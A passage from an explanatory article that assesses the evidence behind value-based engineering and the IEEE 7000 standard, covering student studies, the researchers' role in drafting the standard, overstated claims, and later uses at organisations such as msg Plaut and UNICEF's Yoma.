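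Repetition is also a problem. If the same people answer three questions in a row, a mainstream value such as privacy can easily come up three times. The telemedicine expert used repetition to decide which values were central, whereas the researchers removed repeated ideas when they compared the questions. Teams could at least record how many different people named each value.

The studies tested very little of the rest of the process. The participants did not rank values or turn them into testable requirements. They were all students, so the results cannot show how working engineers would answer or what happens when real stakeholders disagree with a company.

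Spiekermann and Winkler obscure this limit when they write that "each stakeholder identified an average of 16–19 values" across three case studies. The figures match the averages for the students and student teams in the dissertation, and they count value ideas, not distinct values. Spiekermann and Winkler also write that the method found ten times as many harms as ordinary development, but no such ratio exists because the students' roadmaps contained no harms.

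The studies also overlapped with work on IEEE 7000, which ran from 2016 to 2021; the students took part in 2017 and 2018. Spiekermann helped start the project and was the main author of its early drafts. The membership list in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of the standard, names Spiekermann as vice chair of the working group and Winkler as a member, but does not name Bednar. It was reasonable to try out the method while drafting the standard, but the results are not an independent test of the method. Official approval of the standard does not provide one either, because IEEE states that it does not independently test or verify the information in its standards.

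### Later applications

Several organizations have since used the standard or the method behind it. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* describes an education technology project at msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy. The encyclopedia article *Value-based engineering* also lists the City of Vienna's platform for residents, a training provider's business software and a European project on cultured meat and seafood. The talk *Value based engineering* (2020) applied a draft of the standard to an AI system for finding untapped talent in Africa. It covered eliciting and ranking values and translating them into requirements, but not the later design phase.

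The most concrete reports of what happened afterwards come from Spiekermann's own group. Spiekermann and Winkler quote the chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform, who would use the method again and estimated that it brought an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system. At the telemedicine start-up, however, the business purpose was already fixed, and managers had limited willingness to change the product's aims in response to the ethical analysis.

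These projects show that organizations outside the classroom can use the method, but none of them repeats the comparison between the three questions. None appears to be an independent replication of the student studies or a trial that uses language models to answer the questions. Such work may exist, since companies don't have to publish what they do with the standard.
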